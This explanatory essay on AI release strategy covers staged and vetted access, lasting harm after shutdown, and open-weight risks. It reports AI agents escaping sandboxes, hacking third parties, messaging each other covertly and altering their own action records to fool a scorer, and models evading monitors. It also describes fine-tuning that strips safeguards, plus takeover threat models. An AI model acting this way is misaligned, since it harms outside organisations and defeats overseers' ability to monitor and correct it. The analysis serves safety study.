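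Other researchers try to make rare failures show up more often in testing. Ordinary sampling is slow because an event with probability µ turns up about once in every 1/µ runs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) stop the model partway through its answers, use signals from inside the model to pick out the answers that seem to be heading towards the failure, and devote more computing to continuing those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives.

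Another approach is to train a second model to produce realistic examples of the bad behaviour. In *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, none of the earlier training methods beat the simple baseline of collecting genuine examples by ordinary sampling and fine-tuning the original model on them. The baseline needs genuine examples, so it helps least with the rarest failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

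### From GPT-2 to gradual deployment

OpenAI first made staged release prominent in AI with GPT-2. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a much smaller version because of concerns about malicious use. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. Between stages it studied how people were using the smaller versions and shared the bigger ones with selected research partners.

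In August 2019 OpenAI reported that it had found no malicious use of the GPT-2 versions already available, but that five other groups had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The reliability of the first finding depends on how thorough the search was, and the smaller versions may have been less useful to criminals. The replications show how much the delay depended on other groups' restraint, though some of those groups also released their models in stages. Models larger than GPT-2 had come out by November, but OpenAI kept to its plan, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

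Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and kept a useful model from academics who wanted to study it. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that considering how people might misuse a model was the only sustainable way to do AI research. In hindsight, GPT-2 was much too weak to do serious harm, so the episode tested how staged release works more than whether it was needed.

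OpenAI also could not take back any size of GPT-2 once it was released, because it was publishing the weights. It could only have stopped before releasing the next size. In 2020 it kept GPT-3 on its own servers and offered it through an API, which had a waiting list until November 2021. The stages now differed in the number of users rather than the size of the model, and OpenAI could watch what those users did and cut them off. Its later doctrine of iterative deployment depends on both abilities.

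By July 2026, after the failures of its long-running internal model, OpenAI was stating the doctrine more cautiously. It wrote that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers therefore need testing, limited and monitored deployment, and the ability to pause.

Critics of the doctrine, such as Robert Trager, doubt that each new model will be similar enough to the last for lessons from one to apply to the other. The simulation study compared two ways of predicting how common each fault would be in GPT-5.4. Assuming the same rates as in the previous model did about as well overall as simulating the release, because many rates had hardly changed. But the simulation was closer for eight of the 11 faults whose rates had changed by half or more. Experience with one model is therefore a good guide to the next when the two are similar, but it can mislead when they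 differ greatly, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

### Vetted access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic did not plan a general release. It gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems first. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger who had no part in the project, thought the restriction necessary (Willison 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

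By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 additional organisations in more than 15 countries would join, provided they met security requirements. The company wrote that general access would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built yet. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the partners' head start was temporary. Only a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, relying on the wide safety margin in its classifiers.

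The partners' work produced good evidence of what the model could do for defenders but little about misuse, because Anthropic had chosen organisations that were unlikely to attack anyone. Experience with a version that has fewer safeguards also provides little evidence of how well the public version's safeguards will hold. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 appeared within days of the public release.

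Access to the less restricted version has since widened, but only among vetted users. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer model, again offered in two versions, Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 for the public. In a usual staged release everyone eventually gets the same product, but Anthropic has turned the stages into lasting tiers.

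### Restricted features of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided access by feature as well as by customer. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

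Two days later OpenAI released the rest of the model, first to a limited set of organisations and then, "in the coming days", to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even this short delay annoyed users and that Sam Altman apologised for it. A stage of a few days can reveal frequent faults and gives the partners a brief head start, but it can't reveal harm that develops slowly.

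OpenAI also has commercial reasons for a vetted tier. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue. The restriction may still be sincere, but the company earns money from the groups it admits early.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected customers who do authorised security testing. It planned to give access to all approved customers who do this work over the following weeks. In OpenAI's tests the new model went beyond its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs, or 7 in 10,000, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

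Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders worse off than attackers, who can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites TechCrunch for this complaint. The complaint is a valid one if open-weight models can do much the same work. If the restricted model is far more capable, the limits deny attackers those extra capabilities but also hold back defenders who don't qualify.

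### What happens before the first stage

A staged release controls who outside the company can use a model. By the time the first customer gets it, the developer has already run it in training, in tests and often in its staff's daily work. Some tests switch off the safeguards to find out what the model can do, and OpenAI's models broke out and attacked Hugging Face during a test. Harm of this kind depends on what the model can reach from the computer it runs on, so having few or no users offers little protection.

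OpenAI acknowledges that the risk of Astra taking unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as to public release. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra-class models must now pass an alignment evaluation, which checks for such actions, before staff can use the models.

The company also simulates internal use. Before staff used coding agents based on GPT-5.5, it replayed 120,000 work sessions employees had run with GPT-5.4. A second model imitated the tools' responses, because letting an untested model operate real tools could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. For Astra, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as the same exercise with GPT-5.6 Sol.

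In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. How much a score of zero proves depends on the number of runs, since 100 clean runs would still leave open a rate of 3%, and on whether the monitors would notice cheating. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to escape detection, could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. A model that hides its misbehaviour lowers d in the formula 3/(dn), so even a large number of clean runs is less reassuring than it seems.

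A developer can also stage internal use by giving a few employees access under close monitoring, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. But a model that acts on its own can cause harm even in a very small stage. The internal model that posted a training technique to a public repository did so during a single evaluation, after spending about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment.

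## Harm that remains after a model is switched off

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a hosted model may have to stop the model, undo the harm it has already done, and make sure the developer can still stop it next time. People who call hosted models safe because the developer can turn them off are usually thinking only about stopping the model.

Harm from a product can remain after its maker stops selling it. Merck could stop selling Vioxx almost at once, but nobody could undo the heart attacks it had caused. Monsanto stopped making PCBs in 1977, but crews were still dredging them from the Hudson River in 2015. Neither company risked losing the ability to stop, because their products couldn't copy themselves or prevent a factory from closing. An AI developer can lose that ability if someone steals the model, customers can't manage without it, or the model gains control of the computers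 it runs on.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

The formula in the first section uses one term, K, for all the harm that outlasts a remedy. With AI models, K has several parts, and each needs its own remedy.

The harm that remains includes injury. A person who stopped taking a medicine because a flattering chatbot praised the decision may fall ill weeks after the developer rolled the model back. The developer may be able to find such users in its records and warn them, which a drug maker usually can't do. The developer can offer little except compensation for harm that has already happened.

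Switching off a model doesn't take back what people have learned from it. Someone who has obtained working instructions for making a poison keeps them and can pass them on. A shutdown still helps if the answer was incomplete, because a person with half the steps needs the model for the rest. It also prevents the model from giving the instructions to anyone else.

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, can also change other people's computer systems. They can create accounts, copy data and collect passwords, all of which remain usable after the agent has stopped. The developer can't clean up on its own because the systems belong to others, who may not know that anything happened.

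If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can switch off its own servers but not the thief's copy. Nobody can recall a published model either. A thief probably shares the file with fewer people than a public website would, but the developer may not know that the copy exists.

Shutting down a model also causes harm when people depend on it. A shutdown is worthwhile when the harm expected from another day of use is greater than the harm to everyone from a day without the model. The harm from doing without it grows as hospitals, programmers and businesses build it into their work, so a fault that would have justified a shutdown in the model's first year may not justify one in its fifth. Having an older model or a competitor's ready to take over keeps that harm low.

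### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI meant to cut off from the internet. The tests ran without the classifiers that block hacking in OpenAI's public products. GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size took part in what followed. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, did most of the damage.

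The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs get onto the internet through a flaw in OpenAI's systems; an internal team notices some unauthorised access around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and decide not to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload a server that supplies software to the sandboxes; security staff find that agents have administrator control of it and take it offline |
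| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

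OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model with its own task, and had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack.

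The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

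This activity could not have improved the agents' scores. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Many agents had already found the answer by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool a check on how they had found it, which they believed was part of the scoring system but which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

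Hugging Face detected the break-in through its own monitoring and ended it by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. OpenAI could have ended the test within minutes at any point, but this did not help Hugging Face, which could not have asked for a shutdown because it did not know whose model was attacking it. In its announcement, Hugging Face could only guess that the model was either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one.

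OpenAI had 23 days between the alert of 27 June and the discovery of 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's report that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. One team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but the leaders who handled the server failure in July did not understand what those messages meant. They treated the failure as a security flaw, closed the route the agents had used and restarted the tests. The agents found another route within about a day.

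Undoing the damage took much longer than stopping the agents. In the first hours of 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It also began to rebuild a whole group of servers. It found that on 19 July a different internal model had used key material, which earlier agents had stolen and left behind, to regain administrator control. Switching off the first model would not have cancelled those keys. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the family of research models by 23 July, then found one more saved version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

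Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced passwords and access keys, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also advised users to replace their own access keys, so some of the work fell on people who had no part in the incident. The agents had copied some private data into public folders. Deleting those folders prevents further downloads but doesn't remove copies that people have already taken.

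The lasting harm from the Hugging Face incident seems to have been fairly small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently related to the tests. This was partly because of what the agents were looking for. An attacker with the same access who wanted to harm the site's users could have done much more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the incident the most severe case of its kind that OpenAI has identified from its models.

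Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI for their independent investigation. OpenAI agreed the scope with them and could remove non-public information from their report. They could not run the research model themselves, and they relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their agreement did not cover how well OpenAI had investigated or responded, so the explanation of why staff missed the early signs comes from OpenAI itself.

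### The breaches Anthropic found

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The tests were hacking exercises in environments supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have it. They attacked real computers as if these were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data from a company's live database.

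The earliest breaches date from April, but Anthropic did not identify them until 24 July. It had the records all along but had not examined them for this problem. There were six such runs in 141,006, so a reviewer who had read 10,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 64% chance of seeing none of them. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed anything.

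In one of the breaches, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where programmers download code. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company, and the model had used that company's stolen passwords to get further into its systems. Removing the package prevented new downloads but did not help those who had already downloaded it.

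Anthropic sees the cases as closer to an operational failure than a training failure, since its instructions had misled the models. That is reasonable, though Opus 4.7 continued after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three separate incidents. By September, it had found a fourth (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

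At both companies the harm happened during testing, so there was no release to roll back.

### The argument that trial and error fails for the worst outcomes

OpenAI and Anthropic could both learn from these incidents because the damage was limited, someone eventually noticed it and the companies still controlled their models. A long-running argument in AI safety is that the worst possible failures would lack at least one of these features. It has four steps:

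1. Trial and error can correct a fault only if people survive the error, notice it and can still change the system that caused it.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system could fail in a way that breaks at least one of those conditions.
3. Failures of weaker systems won't teach developers enough to prevent this.
4. Developers therefore have to get the first system capable of such a failure right without having seen one.

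The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) covers nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI. He defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that humanity's habits and institutions for handling danger grew out of repeated disasters that left survivors, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. He wrote that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error" because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in that way.

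The argument applies only to harm so extreme that people could not learn from it and prevent a repeat. The deaths of 346 people in the 737 MAX crashes were irreversible, but the FAA and Boeing could still learn from the crashes and correct the aircraft. An AI failure that killed thousands would be a catastrophe, but people could still prevent the next one.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth writes that engineers are good at building something, seeing what goes wrong and trying again, and that humanity will probably be fine if this method works for AI problems. He concludes that safety researchers should work mainly on cases where it fails, such as when a system hides its faults or nobody thinks to look for them. In his example, someone asks a powerful AI to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works, but never asks whether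 it could easily be turned into a bomb. He also worries about training a model on human approval, because it rewards unnoticed faults as much as good behaviour.

GPT-4o's flattery was a mild example of that last problem, because the trial that should have caught it measured approval. The July incident bears on hidden faults. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had altered the record of their own actions. This matters because a developer that learns about failures from such records needs them to be accurate. All the alterations the investigators saw were small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, never about fooling people. But the investigators could not rule out that they had missed subtler alterations.

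The remaining condition is that people can still correct the system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that developers must succeed on the "first critical try" with a dangerously intelligent system. If that system works against them, he expects it to kill everyone, leaving no second attempt. He thinks a solution is possible in principle, but argues that many of the hardest problems won't show up in systems too weak to be dangerous, so methods that worked on those systems may fail on the first dangerous one.

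In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the point at which AI systems could take power from humanity if they tried. One system might be able to do this alone, or several might manage it by cooperating or by seeking power at around the same time without a plan. Carlsmith thinks developers could plausibly prevent any single system from reaching that position, and that they should try. He finds it harder to avoid the point where many highly capable systems, working throughout the economy, could do it together.

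The July incident is relevant to that distinction because OpenAI intended its agents to work separately, and hundreds of them cooperated anyway. It is weak evidence about an actual takeover, because the agents got in one another's way, lost access once Hugging Face acted and never achieved their goal. OpenAI could still end the tests and rebuild its servers, even though agents had gained administrator control of some of those servers.

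### Whether smaller failures come first and teach enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get the first critical try right, but he expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it. He thinks the difficulty lies more with institutions, because a company can press on without solving a problem that has not yet caused a disaster.

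His earlier essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) explains why he expects smaller failures to come first. Before anyone builds an AI system that is extremely good at some important task, people will probably already be using one that is slightly worse at it. Capabilities would then grow quickly but without a sudden jump, and dangerous behaviour would appear first in systems that people can still control.

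A simple model shows where the two sides differ, although neither uses it. Suppose the first in a series of models has a probability q of causing an unrecoverable failure. Each new model is more capable, which multiplies the risk by g. What developers learn from smaller failures multiplies it by ρ, a number below 1. The risk from the i-th model is then

qᵢ = q(gρ)ⁱ⁻¹

Suppose the first model carries a risk (q) of 0.1% and the danger grows by a factor (g) of 1.5 with each new model. Both figures are invented. If the lessons from each model halve the risk of the next (ρ = 0.5), ten models together carry a risk of about 0.4%. If the lessons remove only a tenth of the risk (ρ = 0.9), the total is about 5%, and it keeps growing. Trial and error works in the long run if gρ is below 1, meaning that developers learn faster than the danger grows. Christiano's optimism about research suggests a low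 ρ. Yudkowsky would probably reject this calculation because it assumes that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. If the decisive problems appear only above some threshold, a good record below it is little reassurance.

Others point out that people sometimes get a dangerous first try right by calculation. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, contrasts this with a 1954 test in which an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Those physicists also had a well-tested theory, while AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how a neural network will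 behave.

The 2026 incidents support Christiano's claim that smaller failures come first. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Lessons also spread between companies. Anthropic found its breaches because OpenAI had published its own, and might not have looked for them otherwise.

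It is less clear whether developers learn enough from these incidents. After the server failure of 5 July, OpenAI fixed the immediate flaw but did not change the agents' underlying behaviour. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. Wijk and colleagues had neither kind of access for the research model. One of the three, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

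OpenAI's next known escape came on 20 September, after it had tightened its security, when an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November over the July attack and other incidents, alleges that the company detected the escape within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, until staff stepped in. He also alleges that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 losses of control over its agents but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims. If his account of the September escape is accurate, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape, but its systems still could not stop the run without a person.

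## Why published weights cannot be recalled

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they were running on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop the copies that other people have downloaded.

### How copies spread

Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models in 2023 without having chosen to publish them. On 24 February it announced the models, the largest of which had 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted the files through BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also share pieces of it with each other. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but BitTorrent doesn't need a central server, so the copying continued. By mid-March a volunteer had written a program that ran LLaMA on a laptop. A Stanford group had also turned the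 smallest version into a passable chatbot with less than $600 of further training, an approach anyone with a leaked copy could imitate. Nobody has publicly traced a major disaster to the leak, though private use leaves little evidence.

Restricting who can download a model's weights fails if even one recipient leaks them. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people and each independently has a 0.1% chance of passing the file on. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%.

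OpenAI deliberately published the weights of its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The download page for the larger model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, gives a one-line command that fetches the weights, and the licence lets people alter them and use them commercially. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the larger model had been downloaded from Hugging Face 37.8 million times by 23 May 2026, and the smaller one 68.3 million times. Six months after release, the larger model's total was about 20 times the level that marks the top ten for models of its size.

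Those figures don't measure how many copies exist. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same file every night adds to the total each time. A company that downloads the file once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one. People also get the model from other sources. LM Studio's *gpt-oss-120b* (2025), a page for users of a program that runs models on their own computers, lists another 2 million downloads.

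If OpenAI deleted its page for gpt-oss-120b, the model would still be easy to find. The software company Red Hat keeps its own copy of the files on Hugging Face (Red Hat AI, *gpt-oss-120b*). Several companies also run the model, according to its listing on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever company hosts a model. Users also upload altered versions. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had more than two million public models by the end of 2025 and that its users increasingly publish their own variants. Other copies are on laptops and company servers where outsiders cannot see them.

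Even if a recall could destroy 90% of the copies of a model's weights, the reduction would not last. If the remaining copies doubled every two months, the original number would be back in under seven months, since a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. Takata airbag inflators that a recall misses are still dangerous, but their number doesn't grow. Weight files also don't wear out. People may lose interest in a model when better ones appear, but its weight file remains as capable as it was on release.

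### Why safeguards do not survive publication

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project, points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights loses the remedies it would have if it hosted the model, such as tightening filters or closing accounts. The developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights, and honest users may well want it, but anyone else can run the model without it. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model and decide how to keep them safe.

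Copies of a model's weights keep its trained refusals, but further training can weaken them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that researchers have consistently needed only dozens of training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, to undo the leading methods for making models refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge. People have published thousands of versions of text models trained specifically to drop their safeguards.

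Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia warn that adapting or compressing a model may erode its safeguards without making it worse at ordinary tasks. A company that trains a model on its own customer records could therefore make it less safe without noticing in daily use.

People jailbreak hosted models too, but the developer can then patch the model for everyone. With published weights, one skilled person can remove the safeguards and upload the result for people who couldn't have done it themselves.

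### Testing for the worst case

Since OpenAI would not be able to correct gpt-oss after release, it tried to find out beforehand what a capable attacker could turn the model into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods.

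The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The resulting version refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with web search and specialist data, and one in hacking, with 264 practice puzzles from security competitions.

The comparison model was o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable hosted models. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the gpt-oss version performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web search.

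The hacking version scored below o3 on every test. None of the models could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The extra training hardly helped, because the models mostly failed for general reasons, such as losing track of time or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching public code for flaws on a private machine could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention.

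Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models, so its marginal risk was small. This conclusion helped OpenAI decide to publish.

The researchers did not give the open-weight rivals the same dangerous training as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss would add. That strengthens the reassuring result. The result is weaker in other respects because the training data was fairly small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried putting back the biological material that OpenAI had removed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent.

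OpenAI's 2025 test result reflects the training methods available at the time and the tools that could then be connected to the model. Attackers in 2027 will have better methods and tools to use with the same model. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the tests and withdraw the model if the result changes. OpenAI can repeat its tests to reassess the risk, but it cannot recall the published weights.

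Even so, as far as Casper and colleagues knew in early 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it in this way before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Further training can easily restore knowledge that a model has only learned to withhold. Adding knowledge that the model never had is harder, so some researchers remove dangerous material from the training data before pre-training.

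In 2025 O'Brien, Casper and others filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the finished model resisted thousands of steps of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge, whereas dozens of steps undo most other safeguards. But the filter also discarded many harmless documents, and the model could still answer dangerous questions when given a relevant textbook or scientific paper. An attacker who connects such a model to a web search may therefore get round much of the filter, though Casper and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether a model without this knowledge can find and use the right sources as well as a model that has it.

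OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cuts mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. More reassuringly, they found that an attacker who put the material back might not gain much.

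The model may have learned enough from half of the biology data, or the filter may have missed what mattered. Casper and colleagues say that developers publish too little about what they remove for anyone to compare the methods properly. Evidence so far suggests that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science. Filtering does little to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, and researchers don't know whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge.

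### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamper-resistant training is meant to set a model's weights so that later training can't easily bring back a dangerous ability. In a common design, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model until the attack stops working.

The developers of such defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the models withstand only several hundred training steps at best. One step usually covers several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But some defences failed completely in the independent tests, partly because each method had prepared the model for only a narrow range of attacks. Models that did hold up tended to lose general knowledge and fluency.

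Several hundred steps is not much of an obstacle either, because even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. Collecting suitable data may be harder, though they consider it unclear how much this would slow an attacker down. Only one person has to pay to remove a safeguard, since others can then use the altered copy. If removal cost $100,000 and the copy reached 10,000 people, the cost would be $10 per person. These safeguards therefore work best against attackers who keep their altered copies to themselves.

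### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, proposed rules for deciding what to publish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) divides models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others have stripped or maliciously retrained the model | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
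| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards during development and on hosting sites | Release in stages, limit access to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating whether to publish |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate the model again |

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people might use it, who might misuse it, what it can do at worst and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together outweigh the fourth. Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for published weights than for hosted models, because no later control can make up for a mistake. They ask for an overall judgement rather than a numerical test, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones.

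A model's zone can also change after publication, even though the file stays the same. New software might let the model carry out attacks it couldn't manage before, or a defence that society relied on might fail. Under the framework, the response to a published model that moves into the red zone "must shift to ecosystem-level responses". In practice, this means measures by everyone except the original developer: hosting sites check who downloads a model, researchers trace altered versions to their source, and companies share reports of misuse. The framework doesn't prescribe retrieving the copies, which it treats as impossible.

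If the European Commission asked for a recall under the AI Act, the provider of an open-weight model could only delete its own copies and ask others to delete theirs.

The framework could prevent the most harm in the yellow zone, where a developer can still change its mind. Tse and colleagues cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. In August 2026 Z.AI said that vetted security partners would test the model first, that others would get access through an API, and that it would publish the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework also recommends controlled downloads for approved users, a much weaker option because it gives many people copies of the weights. Meta released LLaMA this way in 2023, and the weights leaked after about a week.

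### What remains possible afterwards

Hosting sites can remove a dangerous model and the altered versions they recognise. This would inconvenience many casual users, because the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads from Hugging Face. Finding every altered version is much harder. Sites with very many models struggle to identify those that break their rules, according to Casper and colleagues, and people who upload altered versions don't always carry over the original restrictions. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights which model a version came from, but a determined person can disguise the origin.

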